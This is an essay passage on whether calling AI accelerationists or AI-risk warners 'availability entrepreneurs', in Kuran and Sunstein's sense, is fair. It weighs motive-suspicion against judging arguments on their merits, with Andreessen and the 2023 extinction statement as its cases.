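*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) offers a clue to why the habit of suspecting motives is so common. Bristow and her colleagues examine the hostility between researchers who concentrate on AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction. They suggest that it arises partly from disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control, which also affects whether people can assume that those who warn of the danger are acting in good faith. To someone who thinks the danger is negligible, an intelligent person who keeps warning about it seems to have another motive. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the danger is obvious will start looking for Andreessen's motives. This suspicion cannot help settle the disagreement because it is a result of it.

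The original definition is a good reply to the objection, because it implies neither bad faith nor error. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism among their examples of social changes that involved availability cascades. They also discuss suicide hotlines, which raise money at Christmas by encouraging the false belief that suicides peak then. The people who run them have honourable aims, and the money may prevent more suicides than the publicity causes. Andreessen applies the term "availability entrepreneur" to start-up founders, whom he admires.

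That reply is right about the definition, but Kuran and Sunstein's own language is less neutral. Their summary describes availability entrepreneurs as activists who "manipulate the content of public discourse", and they call them "manipulative salespeople" even when praising them. Most readers who see the term without its definition will take it as an accusation. A critic who relies on that connotation to make accelerationism embarrassing is using shame, which is one of the five tests for an availability entrepreneur.

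The term is still useful if the critic separates a speaker's argument from the number of people who repeat it. Andreessen argues that new industries will hire the workers whom machines replace, and anyone can check this without knowing what he invests in. But if thousands of people agree with him, it matters whether they reached that opinion independently or copied it from him and one another. Because he understands cascades, the critic has reason to give less weight to how many people agree, but should still consider the argument. The 2023 statement on extinction contained no argument to check, so the signatories' interests, and how independently they had reached their view, mattered much more.
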